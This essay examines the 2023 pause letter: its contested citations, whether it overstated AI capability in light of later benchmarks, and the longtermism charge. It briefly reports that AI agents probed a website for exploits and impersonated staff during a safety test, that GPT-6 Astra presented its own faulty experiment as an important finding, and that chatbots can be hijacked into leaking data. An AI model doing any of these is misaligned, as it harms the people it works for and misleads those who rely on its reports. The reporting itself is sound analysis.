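The software in this story only needs to be good at predicting what people will look at. The path to nuclear war does not require human-level AI either. Two nuclear-armed states compete for a lead in AI and grow more hostile, while AI changes how well each can protect its own secrets and steal the other's. This makes a first strike more likely, and with it a "nuclear winter", a long period of cold that could cause widespread famine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judged this rivalry between states the most important effect for future research, because it could worsen five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram.

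Their paper maps possible causes without assigning a probability to any of the paths, and they called conclusions about the relative size of the effects "speculative at best". They were less careful with Strubell's energy estimate, which they rounded to 300,000 kilograms and gave as the emissions from training "a single" model, without mentioning the architecture search. A reader who doubts that social media has done much to slow climate policy can still accept their general point that a technology may contribute to a catastrophe without being intelligent enough to cause one by itself.

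They also wrote that some risks from human-level AI, the kind of danger that worried FLI, "are valid and deserve attention", and they included such AI among the dangers that current developments could make worse. If states or companies race each other, they may cut corners on safety, and they may still be doing so when somebody builds a system that people cannot control. In a footnote they added that a race between corporations "may arguably be occurring already". FLI's drafters made much the same argument seven months later.

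### The complaints and Tegmark's reply

Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that she agreed with some points in the letter but objected to how its drafters had cited her work. She said that AI could make dangers such as climate change and nuclear war worse without being as intelligent as a human. She added that some non-existential risks are also very important but never get "Hollywood-level attention". In a criticism unrelated to the footnote, she said it was "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a letter warning about propaganda, given reports that misinformation had increased on Twitter after he bought it.

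Her disagreement with FLI was fairly narrow. Two months later she signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 30 May that more than 350 people had signed, including Altman and Hassabis. The statement does not specify how intelligent an AI must be to cause extinction, so she could sign it without contradicting her paper. Her profile on Qwoted, a site where journalists look for experts, lists the pause letter's citation among her distinctions.

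Gebru went further in the post reproduced in ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research*. She complained that the drafters had said the opposite of the paper, and that one of its main points was the harm that exaggerated claims do. Her account is somewhat stronger than the paper. Bender and colleagues did not use the phrase "human-competitive", and their closing list of costs does not include exaggerated claims as a separate item. It covers environmental damage, expense, wasted research effort and the harm that follows when people take a model's output for the words of somebody accountable. But exaggerated claims encourage that last mistake, and the paper's introduction warns about "hype which can mislead the public", so Gebru was drawing out an argument already in the paper.

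Tegmark gave Reuters one answer to all the cited critics. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he said. He added that a citation did not mean the person endorsed the letter, or that FLI agreed with everything the person thought. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of enlisting people in a campaign. Scholars often cite people they disagree with, and it would be impractical to have every cited author approve the whole text.

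But Tegmark said FLI claims that the authors it cites endorse the sentence, which is a stricter standard than claiming that their research supports it. Gebru had publicly rejected the sentence's description of AI the day before the article appeared, so by his standard the citation of her paper was already wrong. It would be fairer to FLI to compare the sentence with what the authors had published and ignore what they said afterwards.

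### The sentence and the evidence

FLI's drafters combined three claims: that AI can pose profound risks, that AI systems have or will have human-competitive intelligence, and that this intelligence is what makes them dangerous. They stated only the first outright. Similarly, someone who says that dogs with rabies can kill people implies that rabies is what makes those dogs dangerous, without saying how many dogs have rabies or whether any do. If the speaker adds that research shows this, listeners will assume that the researchers studied rabid dogs. The drafters went on to claim that current systems were "becoming human-competitive", but they cited two papers on GPT-4 for that claim.

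| Claim | Bender and colleagues | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen |
|---|---|---|
| AI can pose profound risks | Yes, chiefly to particular groups of people, with a warning of "extreme harms" from programs that imitate humans | Yes, including to humanity as a whole |
| AI systems have human-competitive intelligence | No. Language models work with the form of language and do not understand it | They make no such claim, and most of their argument concerns AI below human level |
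| That intelligence is the source of the danger | No. The danger comes from biased data, high costs and people who mistake fluent text for meaning | Mostly no. It comes from the effects of AI on politics, public debate and relations between states |

The stochastic parrots paper is a little closer to FLI's position than the bottom row suggests. It warns that some dangers grow with a model's abilities. Larger models can write longer passages that seem coherent, and people can extract more private information from them because they reproduce their training data more closely. A defender of the letter could say that this is all "competence" needs to mean. But the drafters wrote of "intelligence" and "digital minds", and that wording affects which remedies make sense. Clear labels on synthetic text would reduce the danger of readers mistaking a program for a person, but would do very little about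 a machine that could outwit the people in charge of it.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote their paper to correct the assumption that less intelligent AI is less of a worry. The drafters cited it for the claim that AI with human-competitive intelligence poses profound risks, but they left out the paper's objection to that assumption, which readers of the claim will naturally make.

### What the other cited authors did

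Only two of the twelve cited works had an author whose objections Reuters reported, while at least five had an author who publicly supported the letter. Tegmark and Russell both appear in the Future of Life Institute's published sample of signatories. So do Michael Osborne of Oxford, who co-wrote the paper by Cohen and colleagues on systems that learn from rewards, and Zachary Kenton of DeepMind, one of the many co-authors of Weidinger's catalogue of harms from language models. Hendrycks defended the letter to Reuters.

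Their support is uneven evidence that the citations were fair. Tegmark runs FLI and Russell advised on the text, so neither was likely to object. Kenton's signature is stronger evidence, because the Weidinger catalogue of harms, like the stochastic parrots paper, deals mainly with the language models of its time. At least one person who had worked on those harms saw no conflict between that work and a pause. But he was one of many authors, and he may have signed the letter without checking its footnotes.

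Reuters reported no objection from Bostrom, Carlsmith, Christian, Ngo or Eloundou. This tells us little, since scholars who are content with a citation have no reason to say so, and unhappy ones may not think it worth objecting. Bostrom, Carlsmith and Ngo also had less cause to complain, because they had written about the kind of machine the letter described. Bucknall's opinion would be more useful, because he was first author on one of the disputed papers, but the article quotes only Dori-Hacohen.

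### Misleading context

FLI put both papers in a misleading context, though it did not misquote anyone. Suppose researchers find that drivers are crashing because advertisements have persuaded them that their cars can steer themselves. A campaigner then cites the study as evidence that "self-driving cars can be deadly". The study does record deaths, but people who see the citation will believe that the cars can drive themselves, which is the belief that caused the crashes. The drafters treated the stochastic parrots paper in much the same way. Gebru's word "opposite" is still too strong for the sentence as a whole, since she and her colleagues did believe that language models could do serious harm. Dori-Hacohen's complaint is milder, because the letter obscured her main point without contradicting it.

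The drafters could have avoided the dispute by deleting the words "with human-competitive intelligence", since both papers support the rest of the claim. The drafters could also have cited the papers elsewhere in the letter. Bender and colleagues had questioned the rush towards ever larger models, which the drafters also condemned, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had described how a race leads companies to neglect safety. The drafters might even have cited the 2021 paper when they called for watermarking. The critics said they had proposed watermarking in that paper, although they had only asked whether developers could build models whose text would carry a detectable mark.

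Carelessness seems more likely than deceit, since there were so many better places to cite the papers. A less charitable reader might answer that citing well-known critics made the letter look as if both research communities supported it. The footnote alone doesn't show what the drafters intended, but they had time to correct it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a questions-and-answers page that addresses the false signatures but not the citations. FLI's PDF of the letter dated 5 May, five weeks after the complaints, still cites both papers for the same sentence. By then FLI knew that Gebru and her colleagues did not endorse that sentence, and under Tegmark's own rule it should have removed their paper or changed the wording.

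The letter's argument doesn't depend on either paper, because Russell, Bostrom, Carlsmith and others had all argued that very capable machines could be dangerous. Without the papers, though, the letter would have less support for its claim that research had "shown" this. Those writers were mostly reasoning about machines that nobody had built. Bender and colleagues could cite an actual harm, a man held in a police cell because of a translation program, but nobody would call that program human-competitive. By citing both kinds of work in one footnote, the drafters gave the impression that researchers had already observed profound harm from human-competitive AI.

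## Whether the letter exaggerated what AI systems can do

The critics objected to the letter's citations, but their larger complaint was that it was "AI hype". They used the word for three different faults: exaggerating how well AI systems perform, describing programs as minds, and blaming machines for harm that people have done. These faults are independent, since a program could prove theorems without having a mind, and its makers could still be to blame for what it did.

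| Subject | What the drafters wrote | What the critics denied |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" | That anyone had good evidence for this |
| Minds | Laboratories were racing to build "powerful digital minds" | That language models understand anything, or that anyone was building a mind |
| Blame | There should be liability for "AI-caused harm" | That a program, rather than a person or company, can be at fault |

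### The evidence in 2023

As evidence of performance, the drafters cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by the Microsoft team, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Bender called *Sparks* speculative fiction, and there were good reasons to be wary of it. Much of it consists of striking examples the team chose, which show what GPT-4 could do at its best but not how often it did so. OpenAI also had not disclosed the training data, so outsiders could not rule out that it included similar problems and their answers.

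OpenAI had also publicised GPT-4's results on human exams, including the American bar exam and the medical licensing exam. These exams work reasonably well for people because someone who can answer the questions can usually do other things the job requires, such as noticing that a client has left something out. Nobody had shown that the same abilities go together in a language model, so a pass was weaker evidence of competence for GPT-4 than for a law student.

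### Narayanan and Kapoor's essay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this objection to exams within days of the letter, in their AI Snake Oil post *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the drafters that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs were three of the main risks from AI. But they thought the drafters had chosen a speculative version of each risk and ignored the version already hurting people.

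The drafters had asked about machines that flood the world with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that propagandists can easily write false stories but struggle to get them in front of readers. Open-source language models had been able to write such stories for some time, and the two had seen no prominent campaign that used them. They worried more about ordinary people trusting answers that sound plausible. The technology news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. A story about ChatGPT saving a dog's life with a correct diagnosis went viral, but the public would not hear about the people it had harmed with a wrong one.

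The drafters had asked whether to automate all jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a subtler effect, with power shifting from workers to a few companies. Companies had built image generators from artists' work without paying or crediting them, and people who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. They argued that a pause would help neither group, and suggested taxing AI companies and spending the money on the arts.

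On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor focused on computer security instead of the loss of control of civilisation. Users had already got almost every chatbot to leak confidential details by wording their requests cleverly. A hacker might get a personal assistant built on a language model to reveal its owner's data or shut down other systems, or might use it to spread a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Existing models were already vulnerable to this, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained that science-fiction worries were diverting resources from the problem.

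The security risk is also a reason to share the drafters' worry about the next model, because an assistant that strangers can hijack does more damage as it becomes more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor called the claim that AI was becoming human-competitive "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that repeats its sellers' claims. They argued that the drafters attacked the companies for recklessness but accepted OpenAI's account of its own product, which helped the companies pose as "creators of otherworldly tools". That is a fair description of the letter's third footnote. But a claim can suit the seller and still be true, and it takes independent testing to find out whether it is.

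The essay's last argument was that the technology would be impossible to contain. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, the price was falling quickly, and the knowledge was already widespread. Progress now came mainly from connecting models to other software, not from making them bigger. Programmers had compressed a version of Meta's LLaMA model to four gigabytes, small enough to run on a 2020 MacBook Air. Narayanan and Kapoor put that model in the same class as GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They wanted governments to rely on product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for search engines, personal assistants and medical software.

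Narayanan and Kapoor's point is a strong argument against recalling models that people already have on their laptops, but the letter did not propose that. FLI wanted to stop only the largest training runs, and the companies that run them now spend far more than they did in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Part of that pays for running models for customers, but a government can find a company that spends on this scale much more easily than it can find a hobbyist. The argument does suggest that a pause could work only for a limited time, because what only the largest laboratories can afford one year often becomes cheap later.

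### FLI's reply

The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype on its questions-and-answers page of 31 March with a stronger claim than the letter's. The drafters had written that AI systems were "becoming" human-competitive, but the institute now wrote that they were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", without citing any further tests. It added that AI systems were growing more powerful, whatever people called them.

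That last point is about the direction of progress, so a critic could accept it and still think the letter had exaggerated what GPT-4 could do. FLI neither defended nor withdrew the phrase "digital minds". It had a better reply elsewhere on the same page, where it listed measures it had supported, including action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. FLI and its critics therefore agreed that companies should not oversell their products.

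### What AI systems have done since

AI systems have since produced results that almost anyone would accept as human-competitive. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, follows from the generalised one and had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

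These results avoid the main weaknesses of the 2023 evidence. A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Solving such problems is also mathematicians' actual work, whereas passing an exam is only a rough guide to whether somebody could do a job.

Some of Bender's advice now looks dated. In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), she said that people should treat a chatbot's answers as "noninformation", because the program predicts which words are likely to come next and does not look anything up. This was sensible at the time. Her interviewer had asked a chatbot about recent bank failures, and it consistently got the dates wrong. But "noninformation" is the wrong word for a correct proof. Bender did say that chatbots were safer when users could check the answers themselves, and proofs in Lean are among the easiest answers to check.

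In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, launched the ARC-AGI-3 test. It places a model in small interactive worlds where the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. At launch, people could solve all of them, while the best models scored under 1%. Six months later, a new model scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In the announcement, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt said the model had beaten the foundation's human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels.

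OpenAI got that score with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, a software company, thought this arguably fair if OpenAI's commercial products work the same way, but objected that OpenAI's chart compared it with the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions. MindStudio also reported that ARC Prize regards the result as a real step forward in interactive reasoning but not as proof of general intelligence.

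Models do less well at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of online freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, that an AI system can complete from start to finish. The best system completed 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it uses for employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned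 no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Three weeks later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. So Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about exams still applies, since a model can top the benchmarks and still fall short at ordinary work.

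The uniform failure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes the models look less capable than they are.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests AI models on 544 questions that are simple for people but that at least one recent model had got wrong. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote the questions. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three slight variations. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each question in a group four times. On that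 measure, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have given sixteen correct answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. A company that knew which questions to avoid could work around these errors more easily than random ones.

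People made mistakes too. A single person got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only those that at least three in four people could answer. They didn't ask anyone the same question more than once, so their results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models.

People and models made different kinds of errors, however. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, while models did the reverse. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Because their abilities are uneven, the models cannot be ranked overall as above or below humans.

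Gebru's objection to calling language models human-competitive has not held up as a judgement about performance. In mathematics, the phrase now understates what they can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AGI as a "fever dream" also looks premature, now that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. The letter's drafters were right about where AI was going, but on the evidence available in March 2023, the critics were right that the letter exaggerated how far it had got. More than two years later, the best AI system could still complete only one freelance project in forty.

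### The critics' position now

Bender has not changed her mind. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated technologies. They prefer to speak of automation and to ask what a company is automating: deciding on bail or loans, sorting photographs, choosing what appears in a news feed, translating, or producing text and images. This is useful advice for judging a product, because a buyer cannot conclude from a good translation program that software should decide who gets bail.

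Bender and Hanna finished the book in late 2024, before the results in mathematics, but Bender's later work makes the same argument. She lists a December 2025 article with Hanna whose Japanese title predicts that productivity gains from AI will prove an illusion, and a March 2026 article in Italian on why ChatGPT seems intelligent but isn't really. In May 2026 she told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products were "unsubstantiated claims of power". A company can still exaggerate a particular danger, but claims that the best models are powerful are no longer, in general, unsubstantiated.

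Narayanan and Kapoor's position fits the evidence better. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations had to learn how to use them. They expect AI to have large effects but reject the picture of it as a new species that might soon take over. Results in mathematics do not refute this position, because it concerns how quickly people put an ability to use. Hong and colleagues also observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, and suggest that work that is 65% acceptable still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. They expect much more impact once models can do whole tasks acceptably. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months, which is a reason to doubt that this impact will take decades.

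### Whether performance shows understanding

The critics' claim that language models understand nothing is harder to test. Bender points out that readers imagine a mind behind any fluent text, which explains why fluent writing is poor evidence of a mind. But people imagine minds behind one another's words in the same way, so this does not show that language models lack one.

Emily Bender likes to call AI "SALAMI", Stefano Quintarelli's acronym for "systematic approaches to learning algorithms and machine inferences". The name makes it sound silly to ask whether AI has feelings. It helps counter the glamour of the word "intelligence", but it isn't an argument that AI lacks feelings, because the question sounds equally silly when a brain is described as about a kilogram and a half of fat, protein and water.

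Whether the new results count against Bender depends on what "understanding" means. It can mean using information correctly in a new situation. Models now do this often, and a program that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game is hard to describe as merely joining likely words together. Some of their mistakes still fit that description. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle with a crucial detail changed. But people make similar mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three answered with the name of a real treaty.

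"Understanding" can also mean grasping what words refer to, or having experiences. No score can settle whether a program does either, because two people could agree about every answer a model will ever give and still disagree about whether it means anything by them. Bender's argument in the stochastic parrots paper rests on how language models learn, not how well they perform. But it concerned programs that learn only from text, and it would need some changes to apply to newer models that also take in pictures.

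Bender and Hanna make their position even harder to test when they write that some tasks "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". A machine has now proved a famous theorem, so they were wrong if that is one of those tasks. If they reply that it can't be one because a machine did it, no result could count against their claim.

The letter's drafters had no better evidence on their side. FLI offered only high exam scores to show that GPT-4 was a "digital mind", and such scores do not show that. The drafters also didn't need the phrase, because a system that planned better than people could be dangerous without having any experiences, just as a chess program can beat everyone alive without having any. If they had written "systems" instead of "minds", their case for a pause would have been just as strong, and Bender would have had much less to object to.

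### Who is to blame

Better models do not change who is responsible for harm, because that is a moral and legal question. Bender and Hanna describe the arrest of Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. Facial recognition software had searched 49 million photographs and wrongly matched his driving licence to a video of a theft. Detroit detectives trusted the match and did not admit the mistake until he held the picture from the video next to his own face. The police chose to rely on the software and could have compared the faces themselves. They would have been just as responsible if the software had been right 99% of the time, and perhaps more tempted not to check.

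Responsibility is harder to trace when a system acts for long periods without supervision. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during another organisation's safety test. Epoch AI wrote in its headline that "AI agents attempted exploits", the kind of phrase the critics dislike, but it named the company involved, Trajectory Labs, in the next line. Anyone investigating the incident needs to know both what the agents did and who was running them. The letter's phrase "AI-caused harm" does no damage if people also ask who was running the AI.

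The critics' objection applies much better to the companies than to the letter. In its launch announcement, OpenAI told customers that they could delegate work to GPT-6 Astra and trust its judgement. When Epoch tested the model, it mistook its own faulty experiment for a discovery. A customer who took OpenAI's advice might have published the result and then found it difficult to say whose mistake it was. A model that is usually right may be more dangerous to that customer than the chatbots of 2023, whose errors were easier to spot.

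## Whether longtermism was behind the letter

Gebru and colleagues blamed the letter's exaggerations on longtermism and called FLI a longtermist organisation. Even if they were right about FLI, the people who signed the letter may have had other reasons, and its argument may convince someone who cares only about people alive today. FLI's history is the best evidence of the organisers' motives, but it doesn't show whether the argument depends on longtermism.

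### How the longtermist argument works

The best-known version comes from Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* the drafters cited. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when people live or whether they exist yet. He then estimated how many lives an existential catastrophe would prevent:

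1. Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years.
2. It can support at least a billion people at a time.
3. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.
4. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) therefore saves 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, or 100 million.

This was his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out space colonies and minds that run on computers. He also borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all the history that could have followed.

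The eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of 10^16, so by this arithmetic almost nothing that happens to them matters much unless it also affects the distant future. The wrongful arrest of a man because of a translation program would hardly count. Bostrom wrote that one might argue that even the "tiniest reduction" in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, objects that this reasoning would allow people to neglect or harm the living for the sake of those who might exist later.

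Longtermists have several answers. Bostrom offered his principle, "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", only as a rule of thumb, because there are moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that longtermist philosophers treat arguments for sacrificing people to achieve an infinitesimal cut in risk as a paradox to solve rather than as a policy. Large funders in the movement pay for work that helps people now as well as in the future. Brennan also points out that most people already care about future generations when they accept higher fuel prices to limit climate change.

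The climate example shows that concern for people not yet born is ordinary, but not that their interests should outweigh those of the living by a million to one. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, want longtermists to succeed in politics but admit that the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that followed it strictly would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose the support of most voters. The critics are therefore right about what the argument implies, though Brennan is right that longtermists rarely act on those implications.

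Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepted Bostrom's moral assumptions for the sake of argument but disputed his arithmetic. Humanity can have a billion-year future only if it survives every century until then. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, it would need an average extinction risk of less than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%, and people today can do little about the risks of distant centuries.

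Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. If humanity gets through this one, it can expect about five centuries of life, counting the present one, or five billion lives in Bostrom's world of a billion people. Cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 then saves about 50 lives in expectation, instead of 100 million.

Thorstad found a similar effect in a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological threats. One version of the original model put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he added a total extinction risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, because removing one danger is worth less if another is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Longtermists can avoid this result if they have good grounds to believe that the risk is high now but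 will soon fall permanently, though their case then depends on that forecast as well as on a moral principle.

### FLI's connections with longtermism

The critics had good reason to associate FLI with this way of thinking. FLI's *Our mission* lists reducing "large-scale harm and existential risk" among its aims. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five founders, is among the wealthy donors whom Gebru and Torres connect with longtermism and related movements. FLI has also received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder in effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and many longtermists belong to it. The drafters' citations of Bostrom and Carlsmith also support the association.

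Gebru had criticised this network before FLI published anything about a pause. In a 2022 Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, she examined how effective altruism had influenced AI research and created a race to develop harmful systems. She therefore knew the movement well when the letter appeared, but she also already had a theory she could apply to the letter.

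Torres gave Popular Science a similar account, in which longtermists promoted AGI as "this messianic thing that's going to save humanity", billionaires believed them, and companies began building what they saw as its precursors. Then the same people became frightened by the speed of progress. This could explain why a movement that hoped for AGI later asked for a pause. But people who helped start the race to build AGI can still be right that it has become dangerous, and they may know more about it than most.

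These connections make it likely that longtermist ideas influenced some of the people behind the letter, but they do not show that FLI's staff were thinking mainly of people not yet born. FLI has since placed more emphasis on some of the critics' concerns. *FLI Open Letters* includes a joint letter of October 2023 with Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, which proposed three US policies to address both present and future harms. FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024) names concentrated power as one way AI could threaten humanity. However, FLI published both after the critics had complained, so they are weak evidence of what its staff cared about in March 2023.

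### TESCREAL and eugenics

Gebru and Torres developed the charge in a 2024 paper on the movements that, in their view, drive the race to build AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for longtermism and six other movements, which Brennan describes roughly as follows:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds.
- **Extropianism:** people should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
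- **Singularitarianism:** people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
- **Cosmism:** nearly the same as extropianism.
- **Rationalism:** a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people form beliefs and make decisions.
- **Effective altruism:** the movement that Open Philanthropy supports.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's history of these ideas, which begins with Francis Galton, the nineteenth-century scientist whose work gave rise to eugenics. They describe a second wave of eugenics in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of changing people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, was also a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.

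Gebru and Torres argue that all seven movements have links to transhumanism, share many members and promise either paradise or doom. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page introducing the paper, adds that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". As evidence, Gebru and Torres quote offensive remarks by leading figures and point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ. They also argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for harm they have already done.

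The acronym TESCREAL is useful for showing outsiders what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Brennan compares it to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But it groups together people who want opposite things from governments. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen, who also falls under the label, thinks delay would lead to the deaths of people whom AI could save. Readers therefore can't infer from the label whether someone would support the pause letter.

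Gebru and Torres partly anticipated this objection. Globaia, which published a simplified guide to their paper, notes their caveat that not everyone connected with these movements holds all the views, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to the movements. The caveat makes the paper fairer but harder to use against the letter, because a critic would need evidence about a particular drafter to show that longtermism or transhumanism influenced that person.

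The origin of an idea does not determine whether it is true. Galton developed correlation and regression as well as eugenics, and researchers now use those statistical methods to detect racial bias in algorithms. Such a history is still a good reason to check whether old prejudices have survived, and Gebru and Torres claim that they have. But quotations from prominent people show only that some members of the movement hold such views, not how common they are. Neither the history nor the quotations help determine whether engineers can control a very capable machine.

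Their best argument about safety does not depend on the history. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant for every possible task, because nobody can specify what it should and should not do. They would rather engineers build systems with defined purposes. This argument supports stopping work on ever more general models, which is close to what FLI asked for.

### Whether the argument needs future generations

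The drafters argued that companies were racing to build systems they could not control, that such systems might do great harm, and that companies should stop until they had good reason to think the next ones were safe. They also wrote about the "history of life on Earth" and humanity's "flourishing future", which are phrases a longtermist might choose. But they did not mention people who do not yet exist in any step of their argument, and a system that killed everyone next year would kill eight billion people who are alive now.

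The lower the probability of disaster, the more the case for a pause depends on counting future generations. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, which would justify a large sacrifice. At one in a billion, the expected toll falls to eight deaths, and delaying new medicines by six months could easily cause more. Somebody who thought the risk was that small might need Bostrom's 10^16 future lives to justify a pause. FLI thought AGI might come soon and wasn't relying on such small odds.

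Shulman and Thornley tried to show that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

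They then estimated that a package of precautions would cost under $400 billion over ten years and assumed that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save more than 180,000 American lives in expectation. They valued each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discounted the total because the benefit would come later. The discounted benefit was $646 billion, about $517 billion of it for Americans already alive.

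Shulman and Thornley's figures for AI are their most speculative, as they acknowledge, and their package doesn't include a pause. Most of the money goes to biological defences, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. But the same method works for a pause. On these figures, a pause that lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth about $65 billion to Americans, and an economist could compare that with the cost of the delay. People would certainly disagree about both numbers, but they could do so without appealing to the interests of future generations.

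The drafters' demand that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" fits longtermism better than the rest of the letter does. Waiting for near-certainty could take decades, and people now alive would miss any cures that AI might have helped to find. Someone who cared equally about everyone in the next billion years would consider that a small loss. But a six-month pause requires very little of this patience, and people who aren't longtermists also demand strict proof of safety from aircraft makers.

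The letter fits badly in one respect with the transhumanist vision that the critics attributed to FLI, because its drafters were wary of nonhuman minds replacing people. That worry is closer to what an ordinary voter might feel than to Bostrom's view. Bostrom defined "humanity" as intelligent life originating on Earth, whether or not it belongs to our species, and thought that people might turn into something very different without any catastrophe. He even suggested that permanently preventing such a change could itself be an existential catastrophe.

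Torres's position is further evidence that supporting a pause does not require longtermism. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, despite regarding longtermism as profoundly dangerous. Brennan thinks the disagreement is really about facts, because anyone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. This describes most of the dispute over the letter well, but it goes a little too far, since moral views matter a great deal when the probability is very small or the precautions are very expensive.

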